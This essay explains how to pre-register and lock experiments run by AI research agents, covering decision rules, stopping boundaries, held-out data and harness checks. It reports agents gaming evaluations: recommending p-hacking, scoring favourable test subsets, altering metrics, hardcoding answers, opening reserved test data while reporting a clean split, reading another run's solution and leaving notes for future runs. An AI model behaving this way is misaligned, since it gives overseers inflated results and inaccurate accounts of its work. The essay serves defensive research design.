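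The compute budget limits how far an agent can search and how much help each condition in a comparison gets. Vaccaro warns against giving a favoured condition more tokens or more time to think. A budget can also be too small for an experiment to answer its question. Chen compared two versions of a search with 20 attempts each and required at least 15 usable results from both. The versions produced 11 and 14, so neither qualified. The budget should allow for failed runs, and the plan should state how many can fail before the result no longer counts.

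### The verdict and the agent's remaining freedom

A decision rule turns the numbers into a conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show why it matters in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs of each. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that immigration reduces support. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18, although the estimates hardly changed.

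Twelve of those 20 runs planned no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of them reported support. At least six of the eight runs that did write a rule also reported support, so a rule the agent writes for itself gives little protection. None of Codex's plans under neutral instructions contained a rule, yet its verdicts barely changed, from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20. So a missing rule does not bias an agent by itself, but it leaves room for bias when the agent has a reason to please.

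The rule should also include a separate category for inconclusive results. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) fixed an exact rule before its first paid run that counted a significant result in the right direction as support and anything else as "not supported". This prevents exaggeration, but it puts good evidence that a method fails in the same category as data too noisy to show whether it works.

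No plan can cover everything, so it should list the settings that may vary. Otherwise the agent must either ask about trivial matters or assume that anything the plan omits is allowed. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce a published study. Four choices about its data, such as how to treat a code for missing income, appeared in neither the article nor its supplement. Different interpretations changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 people. With the original code, both agents reproduced the results exactly, so attaching code to a plan may replace pages of description. If the plan allows several versions of a prompt or setting to check robustness, Vaccaro's template requires researchers to list them all beforehand and report every result.

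Some events should halt the run because they make its result meaningless. Chen tested whether detailed feedback on a program's performance helped a model improve the program. In one run, a software fault kept the feedback from reaching the model. Chen had planned a check for feedback on the first successful program, and it stopped the run at the seventh of 20 attempts. Without the check, the experiment would probably have falsely found that feedback makes no difference. In other runs, a default limit cut off 97% of the model's replies, and the resulting errors looked like a lack of ability.

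### A worked specification

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new fine-tuning method, a form of further training, reduces sycophancy in a small language model without loss of capability. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The specification could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The method lowers the caving rate by at least 3 percentage points and costs less than 3 points of capability. |
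| Estimand | The average difference across training seeds between copies trained with the method and copies given ordinary fine-tuning, for this model and these test questions. |
| Primary metric | Caving rate: the share of replies in which the model abandons a correct answer after a user asserts a particular wrong one. Ten replies per question at temperature 0.7, with the attached prompts. |
| Capability | The share of 2,000 general questions answered correctly, with no objection from a user. |
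| Baseline | Ordinary fine-tuning of the same starting model, with the same number of examples and training steps. |
| Tuning | The same five learning rates for each method, one run each. The lowest caving rate on the validation questions wins. |
| Data | 4,000 questions for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the test. The agent cannot read the test questions or the capability questions. |
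| Exclusions | Keep only test questions that all ten final copies answer correctly before the objection. Retry an unreadable reply once, then count it as caving. |
| Seeds | 1 to 5 for each method. After a hardware failure, rerun the same seed. |
| Compute | 20 complete training runs: ten for tuning and ten for the test. The same token limit for every reply. |
| May vary | The order of the runs, the machines and the file names. The agent logs its choices. |
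| Halt and ask a person | The method's examples are missing from the first training batch; more than 5% of replies are unreadable; exclusions leave fewer than 500 test questions; the answer key contains an error. |

Nobody compares the two methods on the test questions until all ten final copies are ready.

The decision rule depends on how much results vary by chance. In earlier runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the caving rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. The average of five runs varies less than a single run, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is 1.5 / √5, or 0.67 points. The experiment compares two such averages, and both contribute error:

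standard error of the difference = √(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) = √0.90 ≈ 0.95

Two standard errors come to 1.9 points. If the method had no effect, chance would produce a larger difference, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The minimum effect of 3 points is safely above that. If the laboratory wanted to claim an improvement of 1 point, it would need 18 seeds for each method to bring two standard errors down to 1 point.

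Assuming that capability scores vary by the same amount, the rule is:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Caving falls by 3 points or more, and capability falls by no more than 1.1 | Caving falls by 4.5, capability by 0.6 |
| Not supported | Caving falls by 1.1 points or less, or rises; or capability falls by 3 or more | Caving falls by 0.5, capability by 0.2 |
| Inconclusive | Any other result | Caving falls by 2.2, capability by 0.4 |

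The figure of 1.1 points is the 3-point minimum minus the 1.9-point margin. If the measured drop in caving is 1.1 points or less, a true drop of more than 3 is unlikely, so the result is evidence against the hypothesis. Likewise, a measured capability loss of 1.1 points or less makes a true loss of more than 3 unlikely.

An agent would be most likely to overstate the inconclusive example. The 2.2-point reduction exceeds the 1.9-point margin of error, so an agent that only had to pass a significance test could announce success. But the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.1 points, a range that includes both trivial and useful effects. The specification requires the agent to report the result as inconclusive, and people then decide whether to pay for a new experiment.

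This rule is fairly strict. If the true reduction were exactly 3 points, the measured reduction would reach 3 only half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the true reduction would have to be about 3.8. The rule also relies on the estimated standard deviation of 1.5. If the standard deviation in the new runs were 2.3, two standard errors would be 2.9 points, and a 3-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. The laboratory could add that any standard deviation above 2.3 makes the result inconclusive, whatever the averages.

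### How long the plan should be

The specification fits on about a page, but the prompts, questions and scoring code would fill many more. A shorter plan would leave more decisions to the agent, but reviewers might skim a longer one or not read it at all, and their approval would then provide little assurance.

A long plan also locks in more mistakes. SycEval, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues examined, compared objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards, and reported that models caved more to the early ones. Its prompts were precise but flawed, because at the two weakest of four levels of pressure, only the early objections named an answer for the model to adopt. When Gupta and colleagues made the late objections name one too, the result reversed in three of five tests. Locking the original prompts would have kept this flaw in every run that followed the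 plan.

People often can't fill in every field at the start. Participants in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) struggled with this, mostly because it is hard to decide in advance how best to turn a broad goal into exact instructions. The study proposed a two-step protocol in which researchers record a plan, then report any departures from it before they use the held-out data. Vaccaro concedes that strict adherence to a plan may sometimes force researchers to report an analysis they now think is inferior, but considers this a smaller problem than unreported flexibility.

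The best argument for a short plan is that a few choices often matter much more than the rest. For three of Gao and Xiao's six questions, one choice explained 62% to 95% of the variation among agents. For the other three, the most influential choice explained only 14% to 21%, so fixing one or two choices will not always be enough.

A laboratory can look for the important choices by having several agents apply a draft plan to practice data and comparing their results. The final plan would then fix the choices that account for the differences. This need not be expensive, since Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on their whole experiment with 150 agents. But agents can agree because they all overlook the same option. All 150 used one type of regression to estimate trends, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used a different approach. The wording of the instructions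 may have encouraged the agents' choice. Someone who knows the field should therefore check for alternatives that no agent tried.

A practical compromise is to put the important choices on one page, which a person reads and approves, and the details in attached files, which software checks for changes. *SlowLab* (2026), a test of AI agents on experiments they cannot undo, froze 167 files in this way, including its prompts, code and settings. The person approving the page doesn't have to read all 167 files, provided that someone has tested the code and the page accurately describes what it does. If the page and the files conflict, the agent should stop and ask. It should also ask about any choice that neither covers, unless the choice is on the list of settings that may vary.

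## Stopping rules and repeated looks at the results

The sycophancy specification allowed only one comparison on the test questions, after all ten final copies were ready. Without that restriction, an agent could follow the rest of the plan and still report an improvement that does not exist, by repeatedly checking the results or training more copies and stopping when the results looked favourable.

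### How false positives add up

Suppose a method has no effect and an agent tests it at the usual 5% level. One test has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of avoiding one. If the agent runs k independent tests at level a, the chance of avoiding a false positive in all of them is (1 − a)^k. Therefore:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − a)^k

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, if no real effects exist. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. Twenty tests at 0.25% each have a combined risk of just under 5%. But the correction needs an accurate count of the tests. If an agent runs 20 tests and reports only three, the level will be divided by three instead of 20.

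Meta has an agent that helps its staff analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that some staff asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing unfavourable days. Each extra comparison took seconds. An eight-week experiment contains 50 different seven-day periods. Most of them overlap, so the formula for independent tests overstates the risk of a false positive. But eight of them do not overlap with each other, and testing only those eight at the 5% level carries a 34% risk of at least one false positive.

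### Repeated looks at growing data

When an agent keeps checking a running experiment, its tests overlap even more, because each look includes all the earlier data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the resulting risk for two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level each time:

| Number of tests | Repeated looks at growing data | Independent tests |
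|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Half the data in the second look were already in the first, so the two looks usually agree, and the second adds less risk of a false positive than an independent test would. The risk still rises with more looks, reaching 53% after 1,000, and with no limit on the number of looks a false positive is eventually certain.

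*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial in which participants in both groups had a 30% chance of success. After 143 participants per group, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but with many more participants it was no longer significant (p = 0.212). Investigators who stopped at 143 per group would have reported an 11-percentage-point benefit when the treatment had no effect.

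Peeking raises the false-positive rate, but it also raises the chance of detecting a real effect, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. The share of findings that replicate may therefore fall less than the false-positive rate suggests. This helps only if many of the tested effects are real, and when an agent tries a hundred small modifications to a training method, most of them probably do nothing.

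### Boundaries for early stopping

Doctors have good reason to check a trial's results early, because patients should not stay on a treatment that is clearly worse. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, but of the 38 for which the survey got an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one.

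Statisticians measure the evidence for a difference with z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z of 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, the Pocock boundary is 2.41 at every look, according to course notes from the University of Washington (2023). This corresponds to a p-value of 0.0158, which is less strict than the 0.01 a Bonferroni correction would require, because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

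The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts much higher and falls. For five looks, *Group Sequential Methods* lists thresholds of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. They follow a simple formula, in which k is the number of the look:

threshold at look k = 2.04 × √(5 / k)

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains the idea behind it. The investigators set a fixed threshold for the accumulated total of the differences rather than for z. Chance produces only small totals at first, so reaching the threshold early takes a very large z.

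Suppose the laboratory in the sycophancy example only wanted to know whether its method reduces caving at all. It is willing to train up to 20 copies per method and to look after every four. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, it could stop and claim success at these reductions:

| Copies per method | Pocock boundary | O'Brien-Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
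| 8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A single test after 20 copies would require 0.9 points, so the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is only slightly stricter if the experiment runs to the end. The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed late. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, Pocock's five-look design can need up to about 20% more patients than a single-look trial, but if the effect is real, it stops early often enough to need about 31% fewer on average. The O'Brien-Fleming design in *Group Sequential Methods* needs 25% fewer on average if the effect is real, and 2% more if there is none. It is probably the better default for agents, whose experiments will often find nothing.

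The plan must specify the boundary, because the choice can change the conclusion. Pocock applied the method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, giving a z of 2.06. This value did not reach the Pocock boundary, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. It would have exceeded the final O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 2.04.

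Looks need not be equally spaced. Alpha-spending functions set in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk investigators may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. This suits training runs that finish at irregular times. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used the method, with looks planned at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. The trial stopped at the first look, after 174 of 690 planned patients, because the p-value of 0.004 was below that look's threshold of 0.0125.

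A trial can also stop for futility, because success has become unlikely. This does not increase false positives, though it sometimes means abandoning a treatment that works. One trial of intensive glucose control after strokes stopped at its fourth look, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. About 21% of patients in each group had recovered well. Agents could save a lot of computing by stopping futile experiments early, provided they report the ones they abandon.

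### Who sees the interim results

Pocock explains why a trial's investigators should not see the interim results that the data monitoring committee sees. If they learn that one treatment is slightly ahead, some may leave the trial, take patients off the other treatment too soon, or interfere with the random assignment. If they see no difference, they may lose interest. Pocock suggests showing investigators the full results only when the difference is large enough to stop the trial.

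An agent that sees a running score could adjust the remaining runs or find reasons to exclude some completed ones. A separate program should therefore store the scores, apply the stopping boundary and report to the agent only whether to continue. Medical committees treat the boundary as a guideline and also consider safety and other evidence, as Ciolino and colleagues recommend. If an experiment needs that kind of judgement, a person should exercise it.

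### Stopping at any time

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries require a fixed number of looks. Methods based on e-values let an agent look after every observation and stop at any point. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect.

It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose an agent compares a new model with a baseline, using only questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. If the models are equally good, each has an even chance of winning each question. The agent starts with $1 and, before each question, stakes a fifth of its money on the new model at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. For equally good models the average multiplier is 1, so the agent cannot expect to profit, no matter when it stops.

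Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false positives:

chance that the money ever reaches 1/a ≤ a

For a 5% level, the threshold 1/a is $20. Suppose the agent always stops on reaching $20, and that when the models are equally good this happens in a share p of experiments. Its average final sum is then at least $20 × p. That average cannot exceed $1, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%. The agent can therefore declare success as soon as it has $20, even if it has looked at the results a thousand times.

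This freedom requires more data. If the new model really wins 60% of the questions, the agent needs about 155 questions on average to reach $20, and must allow for about 220 to have an 80% chance of getting there. A test with a fixed number of questions would need only about 150 for the same chance.

The size of the stake also affects how many questions the agent needs. If the new model wins only 55% of the questions and the agent stakes a fifth of its money on each one, its losses almost entirely cancel its gains. With a stake of a tenth, it would need roughly 600 questions on average. The agent may change its stake as it learns, but it must set each stake before it sees the next result.

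The bet with a fixed stake is a version of a test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945 and that factories used for quality control during World War II. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that Wald's test was never widely adopted in medicine because it may continue indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. An agent using e-values therefore still needs a maximum sample size. It also needs fresh data each time it modifies the new model, because it already knows something about the answers to the old questions and bets on them would no longer be fair.

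### Picking the best of many runs

An agent does not have to peek to be misled by chance. It can train ten copies, look once and report the best. Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution and that all the runs are equally good apart from luck. The best of k runs is below some value x only if all k are, which has a probability of Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that one run falls below x. The average of that distribution gives the expected advantage of the best run over the mean:

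| Number of runs | Expected advantage of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Researchers often score language models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score is better. In one training setup, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.31 thousandths of a bit per byte. An agent that tried ten worthless modifications, with one run each, could expect the best one to beat the baseline's average by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 2.0 thousandths of a bit per byte, through luck alone. Agents doing automated alignment research have in fact picked lucky seeds.

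The protection that takes the least compute is to run the winner again with new seeds and report only the new runs. Those runs don't share the luck that helped select the winner, so a worthless modification would show no gain on average. Comparing the best of ten with the best of ten baseline runs is less reliable. If the new method's standard deviation were 2.0 thousandths instead of 1.31, it would win by about 1.1 thousandths on average without being any better.

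### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out data protect against lucky results only while the agent's choices do not depend on them. Even a single score reveals a little about the data, and an agent that keeps changing its method in response to scores will end up overfitting to the test data.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on pure noise. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training and held-out data, but no better than guessing on fresh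 data.

Repeated looks at the results can inflate a score even when the experimenter sees nothing but the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, such as Kaggle's. The attacker submits random guesses for the hidden labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each submission kept matches the hidden labels slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined guess would score about 61%, though the attacker has learned nothing about the problem. The excess over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

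Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. It works like this:

1. The agent submits a model, and the program scores it on the held-out data.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the program publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

Most submissions therefore reveal only that they were not a clear improvement. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets the step by a significance test. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did little harm where there was little overfitting to prevent.

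The Ladder relies on what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, the assumption that a researcher cares only whether a model beats the previous best. This assumption fits hill-climbing, in which an agent repeatedly changes a method and keeps whatever raises the score, but it fits less well when the agent needs to know how badly a change failed. The Ladder's protection weakens if several agents share the data and each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a laboratory should run all its agents through one Ladder.

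Thresholdout, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, can compare any average that an agent has calculated from the training data with the same average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the agent learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the agent cannot work out the held-out figure by testing where the cutoff lies. In the experiment on pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

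The formal guarantee requires a very large held-out set. To estimate the accuracy of 100 models to within 5 points, with 95% confidence for all of them together, a standard formula requires about 1,660 held-out examples if the agent names all the models in advance. If the agent chooses each model after seeing the previous answers, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about 55 million examples with a budget of ten. That figure covers the worst case. In their simulation, Thresholdout worked with 10,000 examples, at settings less strict than the proof requires. But many language-model tests have only about 1,000 questions, and with so few, the safest plan is still to use the held-out set only once.

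### A search that raises its own bar

These methods protect data that the agent cannot see. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested a different approach, in which the agent sees the scores but must meet a standard that depends on how many candidates it has tried. The agents searched for stock-trading strategies, testing about 100 candidates per search on past prices. They used the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns. To be certified, a strategy had to beat this bar:

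bar = √V × K(N)

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

V is the variance of the scores so far, N is the number of trials, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z value, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. K(N) approximates the expected advantage of the best of N runs. For ten runs it gives 1.57, close to the exact value of 1.54.

Gençay fixed the protocol before running 53 searches with two language models. The agent reported a strategy in all 16 searches without the bar, but reported "no certifiable discovery" in 36 of the 37 with it. None of the selected strategies, certified or not, had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later prices the search had not used. Some agents could also stop early, once the bar had been at or above their best score for three trials in a row. They stopped after eight or nine trials, which cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and also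 certified nothing.

An agent could get a promising strategy certified by adding mediocre copies of earlier ones to lower the bar. If it has tried 30 candidates and adds one with an average score, the standard deviation falls by about 1.7% while K(N) rises by less than 1%, so the bar falls by about 1%. When Gençay inserted 30 such copies into 12 recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for V reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the bar only to rise prevented it. Even then, an agent that already has a good candidate has some reason to add filler rather than explore more varied strategies, because exploring could raise the bar.

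The agents did not clearly exploit this. When they could see the falling bar, 69% of their candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when they saw only the ordinary scores. With three searches in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

The strictness of the bar is harder to judge. If the 100 scores were independent noise around zero, the best would exceed the bar, which is its expected value, more than 40% of the time, and the bar would be far too lenient. But the candidates were so similar that they amounted to only six to eight independent ones, so a bar calculated for 100 is much stricter. Gençay does not claim that it guarantees any particular error rate. The study also included no strategy known to work, so the 36 refusals are not evidence of whether the bar would have let a real discovery through. A laboratory that adopts this method should first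 plant a real effect and check that the agent can still report it.

### What the stopping rule should state

The stopping rule needs a cap on runs, since every method above either assumes a maximum or may continue indefinitely without one. The cap should apply to the whole experiment, so that an agent cannot avoid it by starting a second agent. If the plan allows early stopping, it should also state when each look happens, what the boundary is at that look, and who or what sees the scores.

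The harness should count every run from the moment it starts. If it counted only completed runs, an agent could abandon the unpromising ones halfway and report the rest as the full set. Failed runs should count too, because they are often informative. If a training run's errors grow until the model becomes useless, that is a bad result for the method, and leaving it out makes the method look more stable than it is.

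The agent must not repeat a run because the result looks wrong. This can look like careful checking, but it creates a bias because people and agents tend to doubt disappointing results and accept pleasing ones. Suppose an agent repeats every run that scores below average and keeps the second score, whatever it is. Half the time it keeps a good first score, and otherwise it gets an ordinary one, so its results improve by an average of 0.4 standard deviations. With the seed spread above, that is about 0.5 thousandths of a bit per byte.

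Some strange results really are caused by faults. The agent should then stop and report its suspicion, and a person should decide whether there is evidence of a fault apart from the score itself. If there is, the agent should repeat every run that the fault could have affected, including those with good scores, and keep the original results in the log. For the sycophancy experiment, the rule could read:

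> Start no more than 23 training runs: the 20 planned runs and up to three replacements for hardware failures, each with its original seed. Log every run when it starts. Score the final copies on the test questions once, after all ten are ready. If a run fails for any other reason, or a result looks wrong, stop and ask. If the 23 runs are used up before all ten copies are ready, report the experiment as incomplete.

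## Making the lock hold and showing that it came first

Under the stopping rule for the sycophancy experiment, the agent must score the test questions once, and must stop and ask if a result looks wrong. As long as the rule is just text, it works only if the agent obeys it. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project in which careful written rules had almost no effect.

### A final test that nothing protected

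Meiklejohn wanted software that could name a song at a concert by the band Goose while the band was still playing it. Meiklejohn supplied the aim, the recordings and the rules, and an autonomous program built from language models did the research. The program proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and chose what to do next, without asking for approval at each step. Meiklejohn estimates in *The Machine in the Lab* that it did weeks of programming in hours.

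The first attempt drifted from naming songs into studying the band's improvisation. The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told it to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split, but it had divided the pairs of recordings at random. The same performance could appear in both a training pair and a test pair, so the program could do well by recognising performances it had already seen. Later it tried to find improvised passages by treating the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed and everything between as improvised. On 38 other performances, it repeatedly mistook composed passages for improvisation, and Meiklejohn abandoned the work.

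The second attempt began on 30 April under a written methodology meant to prevent these failures. The methodology rejected the 90-second rule and permanently assigned each song to one of three uses: trying out methods, choosing between them, or a final test that had to stay unopened until the method was finished. The final test covered all 25 recordings of five songs. The program's first code used the 90-second rule again. While the program was still choosing its method, its analyses opened four of the five reserved songs (22 of the 25 recordings). A label in a data file marked the songs as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from opening them.

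By the time Meiklejohn stopped the second attempt on 6 May, the 90-second rule had spread into analyses, figures, listening exercises and two draft blog posts. On 17 May, after the old work had supposedly been deleted, Meiklejohn found 1,120 files from the abandoned attempts in storage outside the project folder. A later attempt had loaded 131 of them to calculate a cutoff. Removing them barely changed the result.

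This is one person's account of one project, so it doesn't establish how often agents ignore such rules, but it shows that an agent can report a clean procedure while its code does something else. Meiklejohn concludes that every rule needs a check that can stop the run. Software should reject a split in which training and test data share a performance, keep reserved data inaccessible until a recorded release, and halt when the code contradicts the method. Otherwise the system has only "automated the production of work for a human auditor", who has to reconstruct every step afterwards.

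### Refusing to start

The simplest check comes before the run. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* kept its hypotheses, success criteria and statistical test in a file under Git, which records each saved version of a project. The command that ran the experiment first compared this file with the latest recorded version and stopped if a single byte differed. Anyone changing a criterion therefore had to record the new version before the run, where readers could find it. This makes changes visible but does not prevent them. An agent with permission to record new versions can still rewrite the plan, so a laboratory that wants people to control the plan has to withhold that permission from the agent.

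A plan can also stay the same while the code that carries it out changes. *SlowLab* checked the hashes of its 167 frozen files, along with its prompts, model and provider identities, and software environment, and would not start its run unless everything matched. Hash checks still would not have caught the problem in Meiklejohn's second attempt if someone had locked the methodology together with code that already contained the 90-second rule. Both files would have matched their hashes while contradicting each other. Finding that contradiction takes a person or a separate program to compare the code with the plan.

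### Keeping the test out of reach

Once a run is under way, the safest way to protect reserved data is to keep them off the agent's machine. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, turned 1,000 AI papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. While the agent works, it has a visible test but no copy of the hidden one. When it declares that it has finished, the system does the following:

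1. It checks that the agent has produced every required score on the visible test.
2. It mounts the folder that contains the agent's method as read-only, so that the agent can no longer change it.
3. It brings in the hidden test and the scoring code from a clean copy that the agent could not have altered.
4. It runs the hidden test on the frozen method.

If the test crashes, the agent gets five turns to repair problems such as missing packages, with the method still frozen. If that fails, it gets three more turns in which it may edit the method, and the system flags these turns in the record. The test data and scoring code stay locked throughout. Allowing these edits is reasonable, since a mismatch between file formats is not a scientific failure. But an agent with permission to fix a format could change other things too, so reporting the flagged results separately would be sensible.

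Lu and colleagues also enforce the computing budget outside the agent. Each job goes through a separate system that rejects any request exceeding the remaining budget. The same arrangement could enforce the cap of 23 training runs in the sycophancy experiment.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which an agent scored its own work. The researchers gave it the original code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks and asked it to improve the published results. It cheated seriously on five of the tasks. Its methods included scoring only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose a model, altering the metric and writing the final outputs directly into the code.

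For the main study, Zhong and colleagues gave the agent only training and validation data. A second agent ran the submitted model on the test data, and a third read the record of the run for signs of misconduct. The third agent flagged none of the runs, which covered four coding agents and 20 benchmarks. These auditors were language models and could have missed something, but auditors from three model families caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the separation, because Zhong and colleagues had also spent considerable effort repairing the data splits and scoring scripts, which left less to exploit.

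### Five rules for the harness

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, measured the effect of a stricter harness by counting memorised answers. They had Claude Code and Codex each make three attempts at writing a program that identifies verses of the Quran in error-prone transcripts of people reciting them. In the first study, the harness scored the programs on the same recordings the agents were working with and printed the correct verses whenever a program failed. Codex's three final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, largely memorised answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's contained none.

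Before the second study, the researchers held back about 40% of the recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out recordings and isolated each run from the others. The number of hardcoded verses fell to zero. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they cannot tell which one mattered most.

The researchers had to tighten the isolation partway through. One Codex run had used a shared Git history to read the solution that Claude Code was writing in another run. Two Claude Code runs had saved notes in the agent's long-term memory for "future runs on this repo". The instructions forbade neither. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and gave every new run a fresh copy of the project, with no history and no test data. They draw five rules from the experience:

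- Score the final program on data the agent never had.
- Never include correct answers in the feedback.
- Isolate runs through the way the system is built, without relying on instructions.
- Check the agent's own memory and settings for information that passes between runs.
- Register hypotheses, and report each part of a score separately.

The last rule came partly from a prediction that went wrong. After the first study, the researchers expected Codex's solutions to fail on new recordings, so they registered the hypothesis that Codex's errors would rise much more than Claude Code's between the training recordings and the held-out ones. The hypothesis was correct as worded, with average rises of 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. But nearly all of the difference came from one Codex program that accepted a recording of something other than recitation. The held-out set contained only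 two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the program's error score.

On the rest of the task, Codex's programs did better on the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 for Claude Code's. Their errors had risen by about 0.06, and Claude Code's by 0.05. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this a reversal of their expectation and say it counts as evidence because of the registration. That is fair, since without the registration they could easily have claimed to have foreseen the result. But the registered hypothesis passed even though the belief behind it was wrong, because the metric they had fixed in advance gave two recordings so much weight.

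### Testing the code before locking it

A lock preserves any faults already in the code. *SlowLab* compared language models with a conventional optimiser at running simulated greenhouses. During the locked run, the researchers discovered that the system was passing greenhouse settings to a prediction tool in alphabetical order, although the tool had been trained on them in a different order. This roughly doubled the tool's error and handicapped the optimiser. Every hash had matched, and earlier tests had missed the fault because they used an offline version of the tool that did not have it. The researchers repeated the affected runs under new locks and published both sets of results. The correction raised the optimiser's average score from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre and made its lead over one of the three language models statistically significant.

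*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* came close to a much worse error. It tested whether software tests improve more when the model that criticises them comes from a different company than the model that wrote them. The first analysis found a difference with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, far too small to attribute to chance. But the difference arose because a limit on reply length had been cutting off the wordier model without warning. The lock had held throughout, and the fault was found only in a critical review of the finished analysis. With the limit corrected, the experiment found no significant difference.

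Running the code on cases with known answers can catch some of these faults. A positive control contains an effect that the code should find, and a negative control contains none. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, ran every analysis script on both kinds before using it on results. They were studying why a small model plays a shooting game worse in real time than the scripted player it learned from. They first confirmed that their metric, the share of shots that hit, could distinguish between scripted players they knew to differ. They also found that 200 seeds produced only 103 different games, because 98 of the seeds led to the same one. A plan that listed 200 seeds would have implied almost twice as many different games as there were.

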